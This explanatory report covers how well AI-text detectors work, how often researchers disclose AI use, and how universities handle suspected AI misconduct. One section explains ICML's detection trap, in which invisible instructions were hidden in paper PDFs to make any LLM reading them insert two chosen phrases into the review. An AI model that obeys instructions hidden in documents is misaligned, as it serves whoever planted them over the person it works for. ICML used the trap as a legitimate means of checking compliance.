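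The results differ so much partly because "polishing" can mean anything from fixing commas to rewriting every sentence. Karr and colleagues required their LLM to make at least some changes and didn't limit it to grammar, so some universities would probably forbid what it did. As the data scientist Alex Glynn complains in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "light editing" has no clear boundaries.

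Better detectors would not fully solve this problem. If a chatbot rewrites every sentence of the epidemiologist's draft, the final wording is largely the chatbot's, as it would be if she had given it only a few notes. The difference is in her draft, which the detector does not have. Saha and colleagues also had LLMs expand the main points of a human review into full prose. In their harder test set, Pangram labelled 93 per cent of the results "AI". The European Research Council lets its reviewers do something similar with their own bullet points, so a reviewer who follows its guidelines could well look like one who had AI write the whole review.

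Even users sometimes don't know whether AI has only polished their writing or also added to its content. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs occasionally add new points to a peer review when asked only to polish it, especially if the reviewer has also uploaded the paper.

A rule against all AI use avoids some of these false accusations, because honest reviewers would then submit entirely human text, and Pangram flagged none of the entirely human reviews. But it also labelled 75 per cent of the AI-polished reviews "human", so most reviewers who broke the rule only by polishing their text with AI would not be caught.

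A detector has more text to assess in a full paper than in a short review. If it wrongly flags 3 per cent of polished passages, and its errors are independent, it will practically never flag more than half the passages in a paper. The AI conference NeurIPS relied on Pangram's results for many passages when it screened position papers in 2026. But the errors may not be independent, since an author whose style triggers the detector on one page may trigger it on the next. Saha and colleagues' data can't show whether the errors are independent.

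### How many flags are right?

Even if a detector has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, far fewer than 99 per cent of the authors it flags may be guilty, because that share also depends on how many people broke the rule. Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 papers with a detector that catches 80 per cent of the papers that break the publisher's rule and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If 1,000 papers break the rule, the detector flags 800 of them and 90 others, so about 90 per cent of the flagged papers broke it. If only 100 papers break the rule, the detector flags 80 of them and 99 others, and the share falls to about 45 per cent.

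| | If 20% broke the rule | If 2% broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that broke the rule | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80%) | 1,600 | 160 |
| Papers that obeyed it | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged (1%) | 80 | 98 |
| All flags | 1,680 | 258 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 62% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, and it flags a similar number of innocent authors. In the second column there are simply far fewer guilty ones, so more than a third of the flags are wrong. In general, if *b* is the share who broke the rule, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

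*sb*/(*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The publisher usually doesn't know *b*. A population estimate won't supply it, because it counts permitted AI use as well as forbidden use.

At the 0.02 per cent false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, the second column would have only about two wrong flags, and 99 per cent of the flags would be right. But that rate applies only to authors who used no AI. Suppose the 10,000 texts are peer reviews, the rule allows polishing with AI, and half of the 9,800 honest reviewers polished theirs. At the 3.1 per cent rate that Saha and colleagues found, the detector would flag about 152 of the polished reviews, and only about half of all flags would be right.

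Repeated screening increases each person's risk of being wrongly flagged. If a detector has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each paper, and its errors are independent, a researcher who submits ten papers has nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag.

### What the wording can't reveal

A detector could help reveal only two of the epidemiologist's five possible uses of AI: drafting her paper and reviewing a colleague's manuscript. If she asks a chatbot to suggest a hypothesis, find the literature, write the code and analyse the data, and then writes the paper herself, a detector should correctly report that a human wrote it, even though AI did most of the research. The same is true if a mathematician gets a proof from AI and writes it up in her own words. But a detector may flag the paper of a researcher who did all the research alone and had a chatbot improve her English.

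Karr and colleagues write that detectors respond to traces of a model in the wording, "not ownership of the ideas". Rules on AI use, however, are often stricter about ideas than about wording. Oxford, for example, requires researchers to declare AI help with a hypothesis but not with their English.

Differences between fields are also hard to interpret. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27 per cent in theology and 2 per cent in chemistry. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors work unevenly across fields, and Pangram did catch more of the AI-improved abstracts in theology (92 per cent) than in chemistry (74 per cent). But that gap seems too small to explain the whole difference in flagged abstracts, and Pangram flagged no originals from before ChatGPT in either field. Theologians may have used AI more for their abstracts, or chemists may have used it mainly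 for work that detectors can't check.

### Evidence other than detector scores

Karr and colleagues recommend that an institution treat a flag as weak evidence and also look at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation, each of which can show something the finished text can't.

A version history, such as the one an online word processor keeps, shows whether a text was written sentence by sentence or added all at once. An honest author who drafted over several weeks can use it to clear herself. It is weaker evidence against an author, because a long passage added all at once may come from a chatbot or from the author's own notes in another file. It also doesn't show where the author's ideas came from.

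Usage logs are more direct evidence, since they record what the researcher asked and what the AI answered. They can show whether she used AI for code, analysis or hypotheses, or only to correct her grammar. The University of Arizona tells its researchers to keep all their chat logs, which would make checking them possible. Other tools leave less of a record, and Copenhagen chose Copilot partly because it deletes chats afterwards. A missing log therefore proves little, and a log that shows no prohibited use doesn't rule out such use on another account.

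Conference organisers can also prepare to detect AI use, as the machine-learning conference ICML did in 2026 by hiding instructions to chatbots in the papers it sent to reviewers.

Questioning an author tests whether she understands the work. If she can't explain why she excluded 300 patients from the analysis, there is a problem whether or not she used AI. But a good answer doesn't show that she worked without AI, because a capable researcher can study a chatbot's analysis until she can defend it. On a paper with ten authors, an honest author may also be unable to explain a colleague's part.

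Some editors and supervisors trust themselves to recognise AI prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested this ability with 300 non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. In the first round, five people who often used LLMs for writing caught 93 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. Four people who didn't use LLMs for writing caught 57 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. This was hardly better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

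A panel of experienced readers could therefore be a useful check on a detector, but relying on one reader is risky. One of Russell and colleagues' five experts caught only 17 per cent of the articles when the researchers generated them with a newer model. The articles were also journalism of under 1,000 words, and scientific papers may be harder to judge because their style is more uniform.

Readers are bad at judging *how much* AI an author used. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters sorted texts into five categories, from purely human to purely AI-written. They were right 19 per cent of the time, about the same as chance, and recognised only 5 of the 30 purely human texts.

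## Do researchers follow the rules?

Most of the evidence on compliance is about authors whose journals require them to disclose AI use and peer reviewers whose conference or journal bans it. Few authors disclose AI use, but the best-known figures don't show how many of them broke a rule. Under the best-studied ban, probably at least a fifth of reviewers used AI anyway, though the ban did reduce its use. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers obey a university's or laboratory's ban on using AI in the research itself.

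### Disclosure: 76 papers out of 75,172

The largest study of authors is *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, which Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. They recorded the January 2025 rules on authors' use of AI at 5,114 journals in the top quarter of a standard citation ranking. They also estimated how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 per cent of the journals had a rule, which nearly always required authors to disclose their use of AI.

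AI text increased quickly from 2023, both at journals with a rule and at journals without one. The average monthly growth, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 with a rule and 0.059 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.72). He and Bu also found similar growth in the two groups when they compared them within each broad field, within English-speaking and other countries, and among journals with different levels of open access. Three other measures of AI text gave similar trends, so there is little doubt about the growth itself.

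Researchers searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for disclosures that the authors had used AI to help with writing. They found 76, or 0.1 per cent. More than half of the papers searched date from 2023, when fewer authors used AI, which lowers the average. But the rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to only 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025.

### What the study says about bans

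Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) reports that AI use is similar at journals with and without policies, and says this suggests that authors are ignoring disclosure requirements. The similarity doesn't show this, because disclosure rules allow AI use, and AI text could grow just as fast at a journal where every author obeyed them.

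The comparison would be a fair test of a ban, but only 27 of the 5,114 journals had one. He and Bu considered that too few to analyse separately and combined them with the thousands of journals that require disclosure. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether bans work. Some of the 27 may not even ban AI completely. The *Annals of Mathematics*, for example, "does not consider papers generated using AI products", but an author who had a chatbot correct her English might reasonably think this didn't apply to her.

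The study is also a weak test of whether disclosure rules influence how authors use AI. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its rule, so a journal that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having a policy throughout. The comparison group contained 1,529 journals in January 2025, but by October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of them from this group. Because the method can't distinguish polishing from drafting, it also wouldn't detect the change if a rule led authors to write their own papers and use AI only to tidy them.

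One of their findings bears on whether disclosure rules lead researchers to disclose AI use. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed it appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70 per cent of all the journals had one. If papers were spread roughly evenly across journals, researchers were about as likely to disclose whether or not the journal asked them to. This is far from certain with only 76 cases, but it is more worrying for journals than the growth in AI text.

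### Is there one disclosure for every 40 AI-assisted papers?

He and Bu also write that for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use in early 2025, only one disclosed it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) repeated this figure as a count of papers, which it doesn't seem to be.

To get the ratio, He and Bu divided their estimate of AI content by the disclosure rate. Since the rate was 0.43 per cent and the ratio about 40, the estimate must have been about 17 per cent. But their method pools the words of many abstracts, so the estimate is closer to a share of text than to a share of papers. Suppose that AI wrote a share *s* of the text in the average AI-assisted paper. The number of AI-assisted papers for each disclosure is then

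0.17/(0.0043 × *s*) ≈ 40/*s*.

There were 40 AI-assisted papers for every disclosure only if AI wrote every word of those papers. If it wrote half of each, there were 80, and if it wrote a quarter, there were 160.

We can't tell from this ratio how many authors broke a rule or were dishonest. Nearly a third of the journals had no rule, and some of the others exempt light editing. The search also covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections, so it missed authors who had told the editor about their AI use in a cover letter or on a submission form.

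### Authors disclose more when journals ask them directly

Since 2023, the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has asked every author at submission whether they used AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, examined the answers for 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of its journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use for 2.7 per cent of the manuscripts, and the share rose from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent over the period. Half of the declared uses were for language and editing. Although JAMA restricts AI more heavily in letters and opinion pieces, authors declared using it more often for those than for original research.

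The JAMA rate at the end of the period is almost ten times the rate He and Bu found in published papers from early 2025. Medical authors may differ from others, and not every submission gets published, but JAMA's direct question probably explains part of the gap. Authors can easily forget to add a sentence to their acknowledgements, but they have to give a false answer to hide their AI use from JAMA.

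Many JAMA authors who used AI probably did not disclose it. Holzwarth and her colleagues estimated that AI was used in 37 per cent of biomedical papers from English-speaking countries. Even if JAMA's authors used it no more often than that, about nine used it for each one who said so.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) also requires authors to disclose AI use. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25 per cent of authors did so. If the figure is just below 25 per cent, the gap between use and disclosure at the AACR is closer to four to one. Disclosure may therefore vary a lot between journals, and the very low rate in published papers may not reflect how often authors disclose AI use to editors.

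Researchers describe themselves as much more open about using AI. The academic publisher Springer Nature surveyed just over 1,000 researchers in 2025. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports that a third said they had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing, while 39 per cent said they always did. In medicine, 70 per cent said they always did. That figure is hard to reconcile with a declaration rate of 4 per cent at JAMA's journals unless many respondents don't count polishing as AI use, or gave the answer they thought they should. Springer Nature used the survey to introduce a new journal for AI-assisted research, so the respondents may also have been unusually interested in AI.

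### A ban that reviewers had accepted

The clearest test of a ban comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers in 2026 and relies on nearly 18,000 reviewers. Conference papers matter as much as journal articles in this field. In 2025, ICML banned all reviewers from using LLMs. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that the organisers wrote two policies for 2026 because the community was divided. One policy prohibited LLMs throughout reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spell-checkers. The other let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and its background and to polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

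Reviewers said which policy they preferred. Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers, but only if they were willing to review under it too. Of the reviewers the organisers asked, 16 per cent preferred the ban, 34 per cent preferred the permissive policy, and half were happy with either. No reviewer who preferred the permissive policy ended up under the ban. This makes ICML an unusually favourable setting for a ban, because everyone the organisers penalised had said beforehand that they were willing to work without AI.

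The organisers then set a trap, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.
3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any LLM to include both phrases in the review.
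4. They searched the finished reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was merely reporting it.

They found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers that broke the ban. They deleted those reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who each had more than half of their reviews flagged.

The heaviest penalty was rejection of the reviewers' own papers. ICML required one author of each submitted paper to be nominated as a reviewer, known as a reciprocal reviewer. The organisers rejected 497 papers without completing their review because 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken the ban. Some of those papers must have had co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

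The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban at 0.0001, so the risk for any single honest review was about two in a billion. An AI detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would have wrongly flagged about 530 reviews if everyone had obeyed. Agarwal and colleagues say that a flag shows only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point, and is not evidence of the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

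### How many reviewers broke the ban?

The organisers described the 795 reviews as about 1 per cent of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 53,000 reviews were written under the ban, which makes the rate 1.5 per cent. The share of reviewers who were caught is higher, because most reviewers wrote several reviews. About 63 per cent of reviewers worked under the ban, so the 506 who were caught were between 4 and 5 per cent of that group.

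These figures are minimums. The trap worked only if a reviewer gave the PDF to an LLM and copied enough of the answer to include both phrases. It would miss reviewers who asked a chatbot about the paper's weaknesses and then wrote them up themselves, or who pasted in their own drafts for polishing. LLMs also sometimes ignored the instruction, though most models followed it more than 80 per cent of the time in the organisers' tests. Anyone who knew about the trap could remove the hidden text, and news of it was public for almost the whole review period, so the reviewers it caught were probably careless.

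Kim and colleagues, several of whom organised the conference, also measured AI use by surveying reviewers anonymously in July 2026 and by running a sample of reviews through the detector Pangram. The table compares the three measures.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
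| Reviews that Pangram did not label human-written (reviewers assigned to a policy at random) | 52% | 65% |

The right-hand column shows that the trap caught little LLM use. More than nine in ten reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM, yet the hidden phrases appeared in only 2.9 per cent of their reviews. These reviewers had much less reason to hide their LLM use, because the organisers didn't penalise anyone in that group.

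The survey's figure of 22.5 per cent is more informative, but it could be too low or too high. Only about 7 per cent of the conference's reviewers replied, and winners of the conference's top reviewer award were over-represented. The survey also excluded everyone the trap had caught. Those problems probably make the figure too low. But some people may have said yes because of an AI summary in a web search, which the ban allowed.

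Pangram's result suggests many more breaches, since it labelled only about half of the reviews written under the ban "human". The rest include reviews labelled "mixed", some of which may be false alarms. But in the tests by Saha and colleagues described in the previous section, Pangram also missed AI use, labelling three-quarters of AI-polished reviews "human". Probably at least a fifth of reviewers broke the ban, and the share could well have been around half.

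### Did the ban change anything?

A ban that many people break may still reduce AI use. In an ICML experiment, Kim and colleagues took reviewers who were happy with either policy and whose assigned papers allowed both, then randomly put 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. Pangram labelled 48 per cent of the sampled reviews from the ban group as human-written, compared with 35 per cent of those from the permissive group.

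Reviewers were randomly assigned to the policies, so the ban itself is the most likely cause of the difference of 13 percentage points. Their own explanations support this. Of the 609 who didn't use an LLM and said why, 62 per cent mentioned complying with the policy.

The experiment included only people without a strong preference. Among all reviewers under the ban, 59 per cent of reviews by those who had asked for it were labelled as human-written, compared with 47 per cent by those who had accepted it. A ban that also covered the third of reviewers who preferred to use AI would probably have lower compliance. Before the conference, the organisers asked past reviewers who preferred the permissive policy whether they would obey a ban. They concluded that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", but warned that people might not answer honestly.

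The choice of policy hardly affected papers' acceptance rates or scores. In a second experiment, ICML's organisers randomly moved a tenth of the papers that allowed the permissive policy to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers it had moved and 26.5 per cent of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews were about 7 per cent longer when AI was allowed, and the senior researchers overseeing the reviews rated them very slightly higher. Many reviewers under the ban used AI, and some papers in the other group had reviewers who were under the ban, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewing with AI gives the same results as reviewing without it.

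Reviewers under the permissive policy also broke the rules. In the survey, 36.5 per cent of them admitted at least one explicitly prohibited use, a higher share than admitted breaking the ban. Twenty-four per cent had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16 per cent to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15 per cent to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another 41 per cent had asked one to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy didn't clearly address. These reviewers were already keener on AI, so the two rates aren't a fair comparison of the rules. But the breaches do suggest that allowing the most popular uses isn't enough to ensure compliance.

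### Cancer journals before and after a ban

The AACR banned generative AI from peer review in late 2023, and two of its staff, Evanko and Di Natale, later checked whether reviewers had changed their behavior. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, they ran a detector on 29,544 reviews submitted to ten of its journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector flagged only 4 of 12,908 reviews from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms were very rare.

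In the fourth quarter of 2023, after the ban took effect, the number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34, but it then started rising again. In 2024, the first full year of the ban, the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 reviews, or 4.8 per cent.

Evanko and Di Natale call the initial drop a fall of more than 50 per cent, but a fall from 46 to 34 is only 26 per cent. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance. If nothing had changed, two quarterly counts would typically differ by about √(46 + 34) ≈ 9, and these differed by 12. The ban may have made reviewers hesitate for a few months, or it may have done nothing. The study has no comparison group of journals that didn't introduce a ban, so it also can't rule out that flagged reviews would have increased faster without one.

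The AACR study's figure of 4.8 per cent is far below the one for ICML, though both came from the Pangram detector. The AACR reviews are about two years older and come from a field where fewer people work on AI, and the researchers may have used a stricter cut-off. The true share of breaches was probably higher than 4.8 per cent, because detectors tend to miss AI polishing, which the AACR's ban appears to cover.

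### What reviewers say in surveys

Surveys by publishers suggest that reviewers commonly use AI. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53 per cent of reviewers used AI tools, according to its *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025). NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) gives more detail:

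| Group or task | Share using AI in peer review |
|---|---|
| Researchers in China | 77% |
| Researchers in Africa | 65% |
| Researchers in Europe | 46% |
| Researchers in North America | 31% |
| Early-career researchers | 61% |
| More senior researchers | 45% |
| For writing reports | 59% |
| For summarising findings | 29% |
| For flagging misconduct | 28% |

The last three rows probably refer only to people who use AI for reviewing, since 59 per cent is more than the overall share.

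Some of the 53 per cent may have used AI with permission, since many journals let reviewers polish their reports with it. The published summaries don't show whether the journals these people reviewed for allowed AI, so the figure can't be read as a rate of misconduct. The differences between regions also suggest that bans burden some reviewers much more than others. A ban would affect more than twice as large a share of reviewers in China as in North America, perhaps because more reviewers in China write reports in a second language.

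IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, doesn't allow AI in peer review, so a survey of its reviewers should be especially relevant to bans. For *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), it invited 30,570 people who had recently reviewed or co-authored a paper for one of its journals. Thirty-two per cent of respondents said they had used generative AI as reviewers, most often to improve the grammar and flow of a review they had written. UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?*, a summary of the survey, reports that 13 per cent of reviewers uploaded whole manuscripts to chatbots for a summary, which risks the breach of confidentiality that publishers worry about most.

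But only 348 people replied, about 1 per cent of those invited. The survey also asked about reviewing in general, so the 32 per cent would include a physicist who used AI to polish a report for another publisher that allowed it. Breaches of IOP's ban could be widespread, but the survey doesn't show how common they are.

### Why authors and reviewers stay silent

Avi Staiman, who owns a company that helps scholars write in English, says that he has trained more than 30,000 researchers in Europe to use AI responsibly and often asks why they don't disclose their use of it. Writing for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, he reports that the main reason is fear. A paper has to get past several editors and reviewers, and any one of them who dislikes AI can recommend rejection. Staiman adds that researchers tend to trust their own use of AI but not other people's.

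About a third of respondents to IOP's survey had used AI to review other people's work, but 57 per cent said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on theirs. Forty-two per cent would be unhappy even if the reviewer used it only to augment the report. An author who has read results like these has good reason to think that some of her reviewers will hold a disclosure of AI use against her.

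There is less evidence that disclosure harms a paper's chances. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors at the cancer journals rejected manuscripts containing AI text before peer review substantially more often than other manuscripts, regardless of where the authors worked. But the study used a detector to identify AI text, whether or not the authors had disclosed it, and the editors may have been reacting to weak papers. A fairer test would show editors the same manuscript with and without a disclosure statement.

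Many authors also don't know what they have to disclose. Staiman describes an early-career researcher who reports AI use only for tasks he couldn't have done himself. By that standard, the epidemiologist wouldn't mention the chatbot that wrote her data-cleaning code, although the University of Oxford's policy would require her to. Other authors don't realise they are using AI, because companies have built it into word processors and search engines. Some journals ask for a sentence of disclosure, while others ask for an appendix with screenshots of every conversation, which could take hours to prepare and doesn't benefit the author.

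Authors risk little by not disclosing their use of AI. Staiman says some know that publishers don't check carefully, and they grow more confident each time nobody challenges them. Suppose an author thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that disclosure will cost her an acceptance, and a 1 per cent chance that anyone will notice if she says nothing. She gains from silence unless being caught would be at least five times as bad as losing the paper. Staiman's company now receives many more requests to remove the signs of AI from texts, so some authors are paying to hide what they could often disclose for free. His evidence is anecdotal, and he has a commercial interest in how journals treat AI-edited English, but his explanations are plausible and fit the low rates of disclosure.

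He and Bu describe authors' reluctance more sympathetically, as caution while the norms are unsettled. The data scientist Alex Glynn disagrees. "I would describe it as a lie," he told Bradford, comparing undisclosed AI use to an undisclosed conflict of interest. Glynn is right about an author who answers no to JAMA's direct question after a chatbot has drafted her discussion section, but his description is too harsh for someone whose journal exempts light editing without defining it and who honestly believes her use was light.

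Reviewers break bans for different reasons. In Kim and colleagues' survey, those who admitted that some of their AI use was inappropriate or borderline often mentioned having too many papers, too little time and uncertainty about the limits. Some also worried that the LLM had influenced their judgement. A clearer rule would help with the uncertainty, but overworked reviewers would still be tempted to use an LLM.

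A reviewer under a ban also has more reason to hide AI use than an author under a disclosure rule, because disclosing it could mean admitting a violation. The JAMA Network asks both authors and reviewers about AI use, but its guidance forbids some uses in peer review. At the journal where reviewers declared AI use most often, only 0.9 per cent did so. Perlis and colleagues suggest that the guidance may explain why the number is so low.

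## What happens when a university pursues a suspected breach?

A university that suspects someone of breaking an AI rule can rarely see what they did on their own computer, so it has to rely on the finished text, comparisons with other texts, and the person's answers to questions. Nearly all the well-documented cases involve students. The fullest record concerns a doctoral candidate whom the University of Minnesota expelled over an exam.

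### From suspicion to expulsion at Minnesota

Haishan Yang was a third-year doctoral student in health economics when he took an eight-hour exam that he had to pass to continue his degree. The instructions allowed class materials but barred "any sort of Artificial Intelligence tools, such as ChatGPT". The rule was clear, so the case depended on whether he had used such a tool.

Brown's *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026) and the law firm LCW's summary, *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), describe the process. The dates are from McKenzie's *Order of Dismissal* (2025), a ruling on a related complaint.

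1. Yang took the exam on 5 August 2024. The four faculty graders thought his answers were unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas the course hadn't covered. They compared the answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing, including several exact matches.
2. The faculty reported him to the university's Office for Community Standards and recommended dismissing him from the programme. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response.
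3. The office offered him a choice between accepting expulsion informally and having a formal hearing. He chose the hearing.
4. A panel of five faculty members and students heard the case on 15 November. An advocate represented Yang, and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses.
5. The panel decided unanimously that he had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him.
6. Yang appealed on 9 December, and a vice provost upheld the expulsion on 7 January 2025.

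The panel had an AI-probability score, over Yang's objection, but didn't rely on AI-detection evidence. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony as evidence.

This evidence varies in strength. Readers who often use chatbots can recognise AI text very well, while others do little better than guess, so the weight of the graders' opinion depends on their experience with chatbots. Missing citations and irrelevant sources are also common in exam answers that people write in a rush. The exact matches with ChatGPT are stronger evidence, but two competent answers to the same question will always overlap somewhat. Comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of candidates who took similar exams before it existed would be a good check, but neither Brown nor LCW mentions such a comparison.

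Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing to challenge the graders' comparison. The chair stopped him, saying that the committee "does not create new evidence" at hearings. The rule is reasonable, and Yang had had months to prepare his own comparisons. But it meant that the panel saw the outputs his accusers had chosen without seeing how much ChatGPT's answers varied.

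### What "more likely than not" allows

The panel needs to find only that guilt is more likely than innocence. This standard, called the balance of probabilities or the preponderance of the evidence, is far lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Universities in England and Wales also use it for academic misconduct, as do the US federal rules on research misconduct.

This standard could produce many wrong findings if a panel relied on a detector alone. In the earlier example, where 2 per cent of a publisher's authors broke its rule, 62 per cent of the detector's 258 flags were right, so each flagged author was more likely guilty than not. A panel with no other evidence could find against all 258 and be wrong about 98 of them.

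The standard is also usually the same whether the penalty is a workshop or expulsion. When Yang was expelled, he lost his degree and his status as an international student, and therefore his right to remain in the United States. Panels could reasonably want stronger evidence before expelling someone. But take-home exams rarely produce it, so more students who cheated would keep their places.

### What the courts reviewed

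Yang sued a professor in a county court and several university employees in federal court. He asked the Minnesota Court of Appeals to review the expulsion, sued the university under the state's data law, and filed a data complaint with a state tribunal. He also complained to the state's Department of Human Rights of discrimination based on his national origin, according to Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*.

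The federal court ruled against him in October 2025. It held that he had received due process through notice, an advocate, a hearing and an appeal, and that courts should overrule academic discipline only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" circumstances. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed his claim of arbitrary treatment with prejudice, so he can't bring it again. LCW says the case was dismissed without prejudice. That may refer only to his procedural claims, since the judge considered those premature.

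The Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026. The judges asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, not whether they would have reached the same one. Some of Yang's other lawsuits were still open that month.

Five days before that ruling, a New York judge had annulled a much milder penalty in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, had written a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. The detector in Turnitin, a program universities use to check student work, gave the essay an AI score of 100 per cent. His professor gave it zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both classified it as human-written. Adelphi's academic integrity officer found him responsible and ordered him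 to attend a plagiarism workshop.

Marber found several faults in the process. The officer hadn't considered the parents' detector results, and Newby had no chance to consult an adviser of his choice. The same officer also decided the appeal, which left Newby without a meaningful one. The judge ordered Adelphi to clear his record.

Marber also relied on an email in which the professor told Newby he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and advised him to contest the finding. She thought this undermined the accusation. That seems generous to Newby, because the professor didn't say he had changed his mind about the essay. The procedural faults were a better reason to annul the finding.

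Marber didn't decide whether Newby had used AI, and the Minnesota judges didn't decide independently whether Yang had. Both rulings mainly show that a university is much safer in court if it gives the accused a full hearing. Poets & Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* covers a third dispute, which had not reached a final ruling when the article was written. The judge refused to block a Yale business student's suspension over alleged AI use or to let the student sue anonymously.

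### The ombudsman in England and Wales

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews complaints from students in England and Wales who have completed their university's own procedures. It checks whether a decision was fair and reasonable, but doesn't re-mark work. According to the OIA's *Casework note* on AI, the burden of proving misconduct is on the university. The student should receive the allegation in writing and all the evidence, including any detector report. If the university questions her about the work in a viva (oral examination), it should allow for how long ago she wrote it and let her explain how she prepared it.

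Universities broke several of these rules in the cases the OIA summarised in July 2025. In one case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with their earlier work but didn't show the student all of that work. It also didn't properly consider the student's planning notes. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

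In another case, a university gave an international student a mark of zero after Turnitin flagged the work and the student did poorly in a viva. The university hadn't shared its evidence beforehand, and it barely responded to the student's explanation that Grammarly seemed to be allowed for second-language writers. The OIA upheld this complaint too. It reports that it only partly upheld a complaint from another international student, whose university had studied a full transcript of the viva before finding both unacknowledged AI material and collusion.

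Invented references are not conclusive proof that a student used AI. One postgraduate whose essay contained some blamed poor record-keeping, and produced the real sources and earlier drafts. The university failed the student without explaining why it rejected this evidence. It offered to reconsider the case after the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) raised concerns.

The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in a viva to using AI to help write a dissertation. The student had not declared this on the university's form, which asked about AI use. The student wanted credit for honesty in the viva, but the OIA considered a mark of zero proportionate. The university had a clear rule, and the student had been through a misconduct process before. Penalties like this may still discourage other students from admitting AI use, since the university would have had a weaker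 case without the admission.

The OIA chose these cases for their lessons, so they don't show how often universities mishandle cases. In 2025 it found that 61 per cent of complaints about all kinds of academic discipline were not justified, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

### Thousands of referrals at one Australian university

Universities have difficulty giving careful hearings when there are thousands of cases. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes internal documents in which Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for academic misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. ACU calls these figures "substantially overstated" and says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. If the documents are right and the same share applies to AI referrals, ACU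 dismissed roughly 1,350 of them in one year.

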